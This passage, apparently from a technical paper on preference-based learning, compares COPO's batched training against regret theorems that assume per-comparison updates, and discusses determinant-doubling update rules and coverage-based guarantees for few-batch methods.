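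The regret theorem assumes that the policy is updated after every comparison, while COPO's experiments use three training iterations. In a batch of 20,000 comparisons, the bonus for a direction stays at its initial value even after the batch contains plenty of data about that direction. With λ = 1, a width of 1 at the start of the batch would fall to 0.007 by the end if every comparison measured that direction with unit length.

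Updating less often does not necessarily weaken the guarantee. If the learner updates whenever the determinant of the design matrix has doubled, its widths are at most √2 times too large, and it makes at most D/log 2 updates. For 60,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, this limit is about 16,000 updates with a flat spectrum and about 120 with the halving spectrum. Three iterations are far fewer than either number. Verma and colleagues suggest retraining at fixed intervals and do so every 20 rounds in their experiments, but their theorem assumes retraining in every round.

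Guarantees for methods that use very few batches rely on coverage instead. Lee and colleagues analyse a learner that explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret is of order √(rT/β)/C_min², up to logarithmic factors, where 2r is the largest possible rank of Θ. The two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues also changes its sampling policy only once, and its guarantee depends on their coverage coefficient. Neither method uses an exploration bonus. If the initial responses leave an important direction of feature space almost unmeasured, C_min is close to zero or the coverage coefficient is very large, and the corresponding guarantee is too weak to be useful.
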